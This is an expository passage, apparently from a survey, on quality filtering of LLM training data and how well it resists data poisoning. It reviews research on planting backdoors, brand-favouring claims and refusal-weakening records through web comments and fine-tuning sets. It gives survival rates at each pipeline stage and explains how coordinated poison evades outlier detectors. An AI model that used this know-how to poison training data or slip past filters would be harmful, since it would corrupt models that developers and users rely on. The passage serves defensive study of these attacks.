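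Developers began with properties that a program can count. One widely used set of rules, written for the language model Gopher, drops a page if it has fewer than 50 words or if too few of its characters are letters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, tried such rules on 39.1 billion web documents and kept only about a third. The rules removed many good pages on mathematics and science because formulas contain few letters. The researchers then dropped five rules, loosened three and let mathematics, science and code skip this stage, which raised the share kept to 87%. The looser rules also admit more bad pages, and developers can't judge whether an argument makes sense by counting letters, so they use classifiers for that.

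### Scoring documents with a classifier

Classifier-based quality filtering was part of the preparation of data for GPT-3, the first Llama models and several large public datasets. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

1. The developer picks a reference set, a small collection of documents that look like good training material, such as encyclopedia articles or questions with careful answers.
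2. A small language model converts every document, in the reference set and in the web data, into an embedding. This is a list of numbers (384 of them in this study) that comes out similar for documents with similar content.
3. The developer trains a simple classifier on equal numbers of embeddings from the two collections. For any document, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the document is to belong to the reference set.
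4. The developer ranks the web documents by score and keeps a fixed share from the top, say 10%.

This reference set may not have been checked for attacks, unlike the trusted one used to compare sources. For example, the classifier used to build DCLM, a large public dataset, was trained partly on popular posts from a Reddit group where people explain things simply.

If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score of a document x is

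score(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ(x) is how probable such a document is in the reference set ("high quality") and p_LQ(x) is how probable it is in the web data ("low quality"). Invented shares for four kinds of document show how this works:

| Kind of document | Share of reference set | Share of web data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 4% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
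| Encyclopedia article | 10% | 5% | 0.67 |
| News report | 8% | 8% | 0.50 |
| Product page | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |

Encyclopedia articles are the most common of these document types in the reference set, but explanations score far higher because they are rare on the web. News reports score 0.5 regardless of their quality. A document scores high if it resembles the reference set and differs from ordinary web pages. The formula does not measure whether the document's statements are true.

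To test what this selects, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter language models on web data filtered to various degrees, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a test of school science questions, but very strict filtering lowered it again when the reference set was mathematical pages.

They also measured how well the models predicted the text of the reference sets. If filtering selected documents like those in the reference set, stricter filtering should have improved these predictions. For most reference sets it did so only up to a point, and for two of them the strictest filtering gave worse predictions than no filtering. They found the reason when they divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering got stricter, predictions improved steadily on the top-scoring part and got much worse on the bottom one.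 The classifier had in effect favoured the part of the reference set that looked least like the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score measures quality in general. They reasoned that clean data is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should do better even on dirty text than a model trained on the dirty text. To check this, they built datasets in which a varying share of documents had their words shuffled. Models trained on less shuffled data were mostly better at predicting the more heavily shuffled data, as expected. Datasets ranked by the classifier did not show this pattern, and the researchers concluded that the score is closer to a measure of style and subject than of general quality. This is a demanding definition of quality, and a filter can fail the test and still be useful, as the science questions showed. But the classifier does not measure reliability,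 so a developer would be wrong to read a score of 0.9 as "reliable".

### Several scores instead of one

One response is to score each document on several dimensions. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, propose four:

- Professionalism is the amount of expert knowledge a text contains.
- Readability is how easily a reader can follow it.
- Reasoning is the depth of its argument, for example whether it works through several logical steps.
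- Cleanliness is correct formatting, with complete sentences and few advertisements or stray links.

Zhuang and colleagues used a large language model to score 500,000 documents out of five on each of four dimensions. They then trained small models to imitate those scores, because running the large model on every document would cost too much. They also used 21 existing measures, including educational value, fluency and word counts, so each document had 25 scores.

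The scores become one number through a weighted sum:

total(x) = w₁ × score₁(x) + w₂ × score₂(x) + … + w₂₅ × score₂₅(x)

To find the weights, Zhuang and colleagues drew 256 random sets. For each set, they selected the top documents, trained a tiny language model on them and measured its loss on separate text. They then trained another model to predict the loss from the weights, which let them search many more combinations without further training. They averaged the combinations with the lowest predicted loss to get the final weights. Educational value received the most weight, at 5.64% of the total, followed by reasoning at 4.44%, professionalism at 4.05%, cleanliness at 1.17% and writing style at 0.05%.

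They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on data selected in different ways and averaged their accuracy over eight tests of knowledge, common sense and reading:

| Selection method | Training tokens (billions) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 43.78% |
| Random | 60 | 45.70% |
| Plain average of 25 scores | 30 | 44.65% |
| Best single score (educational value) | 30 | 46.16% |
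| Weighted sum of 25 scores | 30 | 47.01% |

The weighted sum did better than random selection did with twice the data. A single good score gave most of that gain, and a plain average of the four new dimensions reached only 44.13%, lower than any of the four used alone. The weighted sum beat random selection by 1.73 points for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and by 3.12 points for one with 7.2 billion. With random selection, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one despite having more data, so differences of about a point may not be reliable.

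CuraWeb, built at the Chinese company Meituan, uses nine dimensions. Four concern expression (writing, coherence, completeness and logic) and four concern value (knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning), each scored from 0 to 3. Completeness means that a text covers the necessary points in enough depth. The ninth dimension, safety, is scored 0 if a document is mainly about a subject such as drugs, gambling, pornography or violence, and 1 otherwise. As with Meta-rater, a large model rated a sample of 500,000 documents and a small model learned to predict its ratings.

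Li and colleagues call the dimensions largely independent, but some overlap a good deal. The correlation between writing and coherence scores is 0.69, for example, so adding up all nine scores counts good prose more than once.

### What a weighted sum hides

Suppose that a filter uses only CuraWeb's four dimensions of expression. Record A is a polished investment guide whose conclusion contradicts its own figures. It scores 3 for writing, 3 for coherence, 3 for completeness and 0 for logic. Record B is a plain forum answer that scores 2 on everything. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

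| Rule | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (a sum with equal weights) | 2.25 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 2 |
| Remove anything below 1 on any dimension | Removed | Kept |

The average ranks the faulty guide above the sound answer because the guide's good writing offsets its bad logic. If the filter added the four dimensions of value and the guide scored 3 on each, the guide's average would rise to 2.63. With 25 equally weighted scores on the same scale, a complete failure on one lowers a document's total by at most 4% of the maximum total. Under Meta-rater's weights, the reduction for a complete failure on cleanliness would be about 1%.

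The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals (1/score), and it is taken to be zero if any score is zero. A single low score pulls it down more than it pulls down the average. If the guide scored 1 for logic instead of 0, its average would be 2.5, but its harmonic mean would be 2, the same as the forum answer's.

Using a separate cut-off for each score is stricter still, but it also removes more clean records by mistake. If nine independent cut-offs each wrongly removed 3% of the clean records, together they would remove 24%. When Zhuang and colleagues required good scores on all four of their dimensions, accuracy was 1.18 points lower than with a weighted sum. With most larger groups of scores, too few documents passed to train a model.

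Li and colleagues use all three approaches. They apply cut-offs to writing, coherence, completeness and safety, which reduced 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. They use a harmonic mean for the quality of expression, because one severe flaw can spoil a text, and a sum for value, because a page may be worth keeping for its expert knowledge alone. This division is sensible for choosing useful text, but none of the three rules helps with a fault that no dimension measures. If the investment guide's figures were false but agreed with its conclusion, the guide could still score 3 on every dimension.

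### Testing whether the scores mean what their names suggest

Developers usually check a scoring model against the larger model it imitates. Zhuang and colleagues report F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 87% to 92% for their four dimensions. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that labels French and English documents as low, medium or high quality, with an F1 score of 75%. Of 1,462 documents that the large model had labelled low, the classifier labelled 77 as high. These figures measure agreement with the large model, not whether its labels are correct. The Gaperon classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a document, so text after roughly the first page can't affect the label.

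A stronger test is to change something that should not affect the score and check whether the score changes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions of each document with three public classifiers that rate educational value, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. Developers commonly keep documents that score at least 3.

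| Classifier | Average, original | Average, rewritten | Share moved across the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |

FineWeb-Edu's average score changed least, but about 1% of the rewritten documents passed even its stricter threshold of 4. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined.

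Some of the increase may be deserved, because a rewrite can remove clutter and broken sentences, and other developers use the same kind of rewriting to improve training data. An automatic rewrite may also add or lose information despite the instructions. But an educational-value score should depend mainly on what a page teaches, and here changing the presentation was enough to get thousands of rejected pages accepted. Someone promoting something can make the same change with any chatbot.

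Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the large model whose ratings the classifiers learn from. Three master's students independently rated the same 100 documents using the model's instructions, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked these documents from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical web pages.

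Godey and colleagues tested a different kind of bias. They hid 35 questions from standard AI tests, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; ten from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and ten from a harder science test. They then ranked the whole collection with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed all 25 of the MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the test questions high, while Gaperon's own classifier did this much less.

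The classifiers' training data probably explains the difference. DCLM's classifier learned to give high scores to short questions with direct answers and a little reasoning, which is also the format of test questions. Gaperon's classifier learned from ratings of general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and every leaked test question is among them, the share of such questions in the data rises twentyfold. The share of other text in the same format, including poisoned records, rises in the same way.

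### The case for quality scores

These schemes were designed to produce better models from a fixed training budget, not to catch attackers. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each of five datasets and averaged their results over ten tests. The model trained on CuraWeb scored 48.07%, against 46.25% for the next best, trained on DCLM. The lead was still 1.95 points after a trillion tokens. Leaving out the model-based cut-offs hardly changed the test results, so the gain seems to come mainly from removing duplicates and favouring valuable and varied documents.

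Nait Saada and colleagues have doubts about what the score means, but they also recommend filtering. In one experiment, they used a filter to build a large, high-quality dataset, then filtered the web again with that dataset as the reference. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8% on the science questions, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the first. They think filtering helps mainly by removing bad documents at scale, and that developers should not expect a filter to find a small core of perfect ones.

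Leaked test questions can raise a model's scores without improving the model. In the Gaperon paper, Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes text selected by DCLM's classifier, but only 1% in the training data of its predecessor. All ten models they examined did better on the copied questions than on the rest, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, though they caution that the copied questions may be easier. Whether a filter seems to improve a model also depends partly on the measure used. Their own models, trained on text selected for general quality, wrote better text than comparable models according to an automated judge, but did worse on standard tests.

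### What the scores leave out

Quality scores are hard to compare across different kinds of sources. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that science pages score among the highest on FineWeb-Edu's scale, so a single threshold for the whole web lets in far more of some subjects than others. Li and colleagues found that the three largest subject areas made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, compared with 26.5% of CuraWeb's. Scores are also hard to compare across languages. Godey and colleagues rated French and English pages with the same instructions, but if the rating model performs less well in one language, a "high" rating will mean something different in each.

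A developer could instead rank each document against others on the same subject. Suppose a science page scores 3.1, which is average for science, and a recipe scores 2.2, which puts it in the top 5% of recipes. A general threshold of 3 keeps only the science page, while a rule that keeps the top tenth of each subject keeps only the recipe. But the second rule also keeps the top tenth of a subject in which every page is worthless. Combining a low general threshold with a ranking within each subject limits both errors.

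Other properties belong to a dataset as a whole and cannot appear in any single record's score. Wu lists diversity, redundancy, balance and coverage. A thousand copies of an excellent article would each get an excellent score. Li and colleagues measure the spread of subjects with entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each subject. Four subjects with 25% each give 2 bits. If one subject has 97% and the others 1% each, the result is 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common subjects that would have the same entropy. Out of 26 subjects, that number is about 22 for unfiltered Common Crawl (4.44 bits), 20 for CuraWeb (4.30 bits) and 13 for FineWeb-Edu (3.73 bits). The comparison shows a cost of strict filtering that the average quality score conceals, because FineWeb-Edu has the highest average of the datasets Li and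 colleagues compared.

Redundancy is hard to measure. Li and colleagues looked for documents with nearly identical embeddings, but even at a similarity of 0.99 or more, a large language model classified 37.5% of pairs as not real duplicates. Requiring several matches before removing a document lowered the error to 28%. Specialist texts share so much vocabulary that their embeddings are similar, so a duplicate filter can remove honest technical sources.

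Measures of a whole set also miss small attacks. In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. In a sample of 50 million documents, that many would change the share on any one subject by at most 0.0005 percentage points.

For untrusted data, the most important omission from these schemes is integrity, meaning whether someone wrote or altered a record in order to change the model. CuraWeb's safety score comes closest in name, but it depends on a document's topic, so a doctor's page about drug abuse could score 0 while a false comparison of two printers would score 1. Wu treats poisoning as a separate defect from low quality. Zhou and colleagues do include trustworthiness, which they define as how factual the source of the information is. They suggest having people rate it on a scale or having a program check the facts. But a source with an excellent record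 can change owners, so such a rating needs a date and a reason to believe that it still applies.

Adding an integrity score to Meta-rater's 25 scores would probably achieve little. The method gives weight to scores that help lower a model's loss on ordinary text. A backdoor that stays inactive on such text barely changes that loss, so the search for weights would have no basis for favouring the new score. Even if the new score had a large weight, good grammar could offset a suspicious record's low integrity score, because the method adds the scores together.

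An integrity measure therefore has to draw more on the inventory of sources than on the text. It could record who was able to write to the source, whether the file still matches the hash published by the dataset's compiler, and how long the domain has had the same owner. It would have to allow "unknown" as a value, which would be the usual one for most of the web. The developer could then set a separate cut-off for integrity, strict for a small fine-tuning set and looser for pretraining data, where excluding every unknown source would leave very little to train on.

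## What ordinary quality filtering does to poisoned records

Few developers compute an integrity score, so quality filtering is the main defence most web corpora have against poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection this filtering gives. Its method, HALFLIFE, follows one kind of planted text, comments under web pages, through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data.

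Comments are hard to place in an inventory of sources. The owner of a travel blog may be honest and well known, but anyone can add text to the page through the comment form, and a crawler stores the whole page as one record.

### A planted comment's chances

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. They took pages from a December 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the altered pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, the dataset for the open language model Olmo 3. Their comments were short questions with answers, 37.5 words long on average. In this table, each share counts only the pages that passed the step before:

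| Step | What happens | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a page | The page must have comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | A program takes the readable text out of the page's code and drops menus and other clutter | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | Rules drop pages from blocked sites and pages with unusual lengths, many symbols or much repetition | 28.8% |
| Language identification | A classifier must rate the page more than 65% likely to be English | 40.4% |
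| Quality classifier | The page must score above a threshold for its topic | 47.1% |
| Deduplication | A program removes copies | No further loss |

The three filters after text extraction together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the chance that a comment planted there reaches the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

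Suppose an attacker needs 250 surviving documents, the number that planted a simple backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). If 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 pages. Text extraction and filtering therefore multiply the number of pages the attacker must try by about 25.

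Other obstacles would increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only about 23% accepted comments from visitors without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, 190,000 attempts would become more than 800,000. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments, which the simulation could not account for. The 250 documents in the earlier experiments were mostly gibberish following a trigger, so 250 long pages with one fluent comment each may not have the same effect.

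Quality filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, the filters still removed 92.8% of those pages. The filters therefore barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones. In the terms used for poison detectors, their retention rate is 5.5% and their false positive rate is 92.8%. Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference between the two removal rates as significant. Figures in *Olmo 3* (2025) suggest that web pages in general fare much the same. Rules and language identification left 38.7 billion of that model's 252.6 billion web documents, or 15%, compared with 12% of the pages with planted comments.

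The filters score a whole page, and the comment is only a small part of it. This probably explains why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback. It also explains how an absurd statement can pass. A comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, on a page that scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

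Advertisements also let outsiders place content on other people's pages, but this route failed for attackers even without filtering. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 93% of the slots, the saved page held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but 76% of the slots held separate frames whose text a crawler cannot read from the page, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser.

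Developers could make poisoning through comments fail in a similar way. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. A developer could also give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive crawls of a page and flag newly added user text. Removing all comments would discard a lot of legitimate material, since the useful answer on many technical and hobby sites is in a reply.

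### Removing copies

Deduplication removes more text than any attacker could add. For Olmo 3, it cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The developers first removed documents with identical text, then looked for near-identical ones by measuring how much two documents overlap:

overlap = number of short word sequences in both / number of different sequences in either

If two pages of about 500 sequences each contain the same 40-sequence comment, they share 40 of about 960 distinct sequences. That is an overlap of about 4%, so a near-duplicate filter keeps both pages. A filter that compared passages instead of pages could catch the repeated comment, but not if a language model had reworded it for each page.

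Graf and colleagues found that deduplication had no effect on planted comments, but this may not hold for a full crawl. Their sample of about 182,000 pages contains far fewer copies, and deduplicating the full crawl would remove some of the pages that carry these comments.

Deduplication does work against attackers who reuse the same text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for the output of tools that people run against AI crawlers. One blogger had built a maze of automatically generated pages to waste crawlers' time. Common Crawl saved 179 of these pages, but they contained only 55 different texts. Poison Fountain, which feeds crawlers faulty code and text, generates a new response to every request, and all 14 of its saved pages were different.

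### Rewriting the data

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the kinds of poison from Zhang, Rando and colleagues' pretraining experiments. They planted each kind in about 300 documents that had already passed the filters, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

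| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding text | Trigger and exact repeat | 1.0% |
| Trigger with an answer to a harmful request | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | Claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a record's wording but keeps its meaning. It nearly always destroys a backdoor triggered by a strange string, because the trigger depends on the wording. A claim such as "Boeing is better than Airbus" can be reworded without losing its meaning, and about two thirds of such claims survived paraphrasing. Paraphrasing may even help them pass quality filters, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that quality classifiers give higher scores to text in the style of Wikipedia.

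Developers also have models write new training text from scratch, which seems to pass on less poison than rewriting does. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that text from poisoned models rarely contained the poison of the attacks then in common use, even when as much as 40% of the models' training data was poisoned. Most poison concerns a narrow set of questions, which developers seldom ask when generating general text. But the paper also presents an attack that does spread through such text, so the finding holds only for attackers who did not design their poison to spread this way.

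### What the surviving records do to a model

To measure the effect of records that get through, Graf and colleagues trained language models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in short dialogues that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked how often each model found a statement favouring the attacker's choice more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so in 52% to 55% of cases. This table gives the increase when the dialogues made up 0.1% of the training tokens, before and after fine-tuning on clean data:

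| Parameters | Increase before fine-tuning (points) | Increase after fine-tuning (points) | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning removed more of the slant from larger models. The scores are based on 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, so increases of two or three points may be due to chance.

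Before fine-tuning, much smaller amounts of poison also worked. At 0.001% of tokens, the increase was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The effect may have been larger in the largest model because it saw more poisoned text. Graf and colleagues trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

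These dialogues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", a format a developer could easily filter out. Plain text without labels shifted the models about as much before fine-tuning, but had essentially no effect on the two largest models afterward. The experiment also left out the web pages that would surround a comment and might dilute its influence.

Developers also cannot count on fine-tuning to remove every kind of poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour during pretraining that survived later training on clean data and was stronger in larger models.

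### Filters that check form

Poison Fountain generates whole records, which should be easier to filter than comments, since those are small parts of pages that someone else wrote. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these records in August 2026. Three reviewers examined 322 of them and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68%. For example, one program did the opposite of what it should whenever it had data to save.

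The team then ran the collection through copies of four public filtering pipelines. For code, they used the one built for StarCoder2, an open programming model. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered programs from GitHub. Reviewers had found defects in 66.5% of the sampled programs and in 65.2% of those the pipeline kept. The pipeline checks whether a file looks like source code, and nearly all of these files did.

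Results for text varied much more:

| Records | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English, which explains much of their low survival rate. Genuine documentation is a more useful comparison, because most Poison Fountain text imitates it. FineWeb's pipeline kept a far larger share of the imitations than of the genuine documentation. Most of the losses came from a single rule, which requires that most words contain a letter, and genuine documentation breaks that rule even more often. Similar rules removed good mathematics pages from CuraWeb.

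Quality classifiers did no better. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for text that had already passed FineWeb's filters.

Poison Fountain has not been shown to affect any model, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no models themselves. They therefore also tested poison from three published backdoor attacks that had worked, on film reviews, code completion and preference data. Each poisoned record had a clean counterpart. In every pipeline, the survival rates of poisoned and clean records differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned records survived.

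### Selecting fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough to score more carefully. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scoring keeps out records that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They mixed 100 of these records with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public set of instructions with answers, then scored them all with a quality model called DataMan and removed the lowest-scoring ones.

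The study used two kinds of poisoned records. Openly harmful records pair a dangerous request with an answer that complies. Benign-looking records are ordinary questions and answers, chosen because training on them changes a model in much the same way as training on openly harmful ones. LlamaGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful records and none of the benign-looking ones.

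| Share of all records removed | Openly harmful records left | Benign-looking records left | Benign-looking share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| 10% | 30 | 95 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 6 | 88 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 6 | 88 | 8.8% |
| 70% | 6 | 88 | 14.7% |
| 90% | 0 | 32 | 16% |

DataMan scored the openly harmful records low, so removing a tenth of the data eliminated 70 of them. The scores of the benign-looking records overlapped with those of good data, and most of them remained after the clean records around them were removed. At the strictest setting, only 32 of the 100 were left, but their share of the training set had risen from 5% to 16%.

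Whether a filter makes the mixture cleaner depends on both kinds of record. If p is the poisoned share before filtering, r the retention rate and c the share of clean records kept, then

poisoned share after filtering = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·c)

The share rises whenever r is larger than c. In the last row, r is 32% and c is 168 out of 1,900, or about 9%. The share of openly harmful records can rise in the same way. Li, Chen and colleagues tried several other selectors, and one called Superfiltering raised the harmful share in one dataset by dropping clean records faster. A retention rate on its own can therefore be misleading. A developer can use it to work out how many poisoned records are left, which matters if a fixed number is enough for the attack, but the effect of fine-tuning on a small set may depend more on the share of records that are poisoned.

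To measure the effect of the poisoned records that survived filtering, Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama 2 scored 1.13 before fine-tuning and 2.25 after fine-tuning on the clean records alone, so even clean data weakened its refusals. Adding the openly harmful records raised the score to 4.42. After the filter removed 30% of the data, including 94 of those records, the score was 2.50, close to the 2.28 for clean data filtered by the same amount. The quality filter was therefore an effective safety measure against undisguised poison.

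The benign-looking records had a weaker effect. Llama 2 scored 3.08 when trained on them alone. When trained on the mixture, it scored up to 0.3 points above or below its clean-data scores, with no consistent pattern. Llama 3 and Qwen2 mostly scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than with clean data. These records came from an existing collection, and nobody had written them to pass a filter. Most of the records that Li, Chen and colleagues wrote with the selector in mind survived even the strictest filtering, and they weakened the models' refusals more than the benign-looking ones did.

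### Checking facts instead of style

None of these filters checks whether what a record says is true. Medicine is one of the few subjects where a program can try to do this, as Alber and colleagues showed in a study in *Nature Medicine* (January 2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text, by adding false medical articles generated by a language model. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. Standard public tests of medical models did not detect the poisoning. The team also showed that a web page's code can contain false text that visitors never see, so looking at a page in a browser is a poor check on what a crawler will collect. AHRQ, a US health agency, says in its summary of the study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable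 to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that such models could compromise patient safety.

Alber and colleagues' defence checks the medical claims in a model's answer against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as relationships, such as "this drug treats this disease". In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, almost as fast as the models produced it. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which would matter a lot to a hospital using the program every day.

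The program checks a model's output rather than its training data, so it doesn't matter how a falsehood got into the model. To clean training data the same way, a developer would have to extract every medical claim from every document, including implied ones, and decide what to do with claims the graph doesn't cover.

The method suits medicine because specialists have spent decades recording which drugs treat which diseases, in standard terms and with wide agreement. The reference still needs protection. Researchers often build medical knowledge graphs from published papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* whether someone could corrupt these graphs with text from a language model. A graph also lags behind research, so a correct new finding may look false.

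Most subjects have no such reference. No database records whether Boeing is better than Airbus, which printer is most reliable or whether a small company treats its customers well, and these are the claims that a commercial attacker would want to plant. Programs are a partial exception, since a developer can run them and test the results. Language models are not yet a dependable substitute for a reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the instructions that their human reviewers had used for Poison Fountain's records. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the reviewers, who scored 0.92 for agreement with each other.

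A perfect fact-checker would still miss some poison. The spam emails that name the supplier have no false labels, and a record that trains a model to respond to a trigger may make no factual claim.

### What filtering costs an attacker

Ordinary quality filters work best on poison that was not designed to evade them. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of hidden poisoning in pretraining data, a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality, because the researchers had made no effort to disguise the texts. Filters also removed most pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless pages of generated nonsense. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched parts of FineWeb that drew on crawls containing 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one. They expected about that many, since their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3% of such pages. Poison Fountain started too late to be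 included in that version of FineWeb, but all ten of its programs in Common Crawl passed the StarCoder2 filters.

Filtering mainly forces more careful attackers to plant more records. If one planted comment in 25 survives, they have to write 25 times as many, which gives moderators and spam filters 25 times as many chances to notice. That is a lot of extra work for a person typing but little for a program. In a fine-tuning set, where an attacker may know the selector, a developer should plan for nearly every planted record to survive.

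## Searching for poisoned records as statistical outliers

Quality filters remove some poison by accident, but detectors designed to find it usually look for outliers, meaning records that differ from the rest on some measurement. The reasoning is that a record just like the clean ones would teach a model nothing new, so a record that changes the model must be measurably different. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that the search for backdoored records is ill-defined without some assumption about the data or the attack. Detectors vary mainly in where they expect the difference to appear, and an attacker who knows where a detector looks can try to make poisoned records look normal there.

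### Distance and training loss

The simplest detectors work on a record's content after a program has turned it into numbers, such as word counts for an email. The five detectors that Koh and colleagues tested cover the main types:

| Detector | What it removes | How coordinated poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | Records far from the average of their class | It stays just inside the allowed distance |
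| Distance along one line | Records far from their class average, measured only along the line joining the two classes' averages | It stays just inside the allowed distance |
| Nearest neighbours | Records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poisoned records are each other's neighbours |
| Training loss | Records that a model trained on all the data fits badly | A tight group pulls the model towards fitting it |
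| Main directions | Records that lie mostly outside the directions in which the data varies most | A tight group creates a main direction of its own |

The attacks that raised the error on Enron emails from 3% to 24% despite these detectors also worked on IMDB film reviews, where adding 3% poison to 25,000 reviews raised the error from 12% to 29%.

A tight group of poisoned records can't get past the two detectors that use class averages, because 3% of the data barely moves an average. Against these detectors, the simulated attackers searched for the most damaging records within the allowed distance. That distance is large when records have many features. If, as a simplification, each of d word counts varies independently by about one unit, the small deviations add up and an ordinary record lies about √d units from the average. The IMDB reviews have 89,527 word features, which gives about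 299 units. A poisoned record could therefore lie 299 units out in a single direction, where no clean record goes beyond a few units, and still be an ordinary total distance from the average.

Outlier filters can miss coordinated records because they assume that each harmful record looks unusual by itself. Grouping the harmful records together doesn't weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common linear classifiers, copies of two different records, one per class, can have any effect that the same number of varied records could have. The proof assumes that the filter's boundary stays fixed and has a simple convex shape. Removing exact duplicates helps little because the copies need not be exact.

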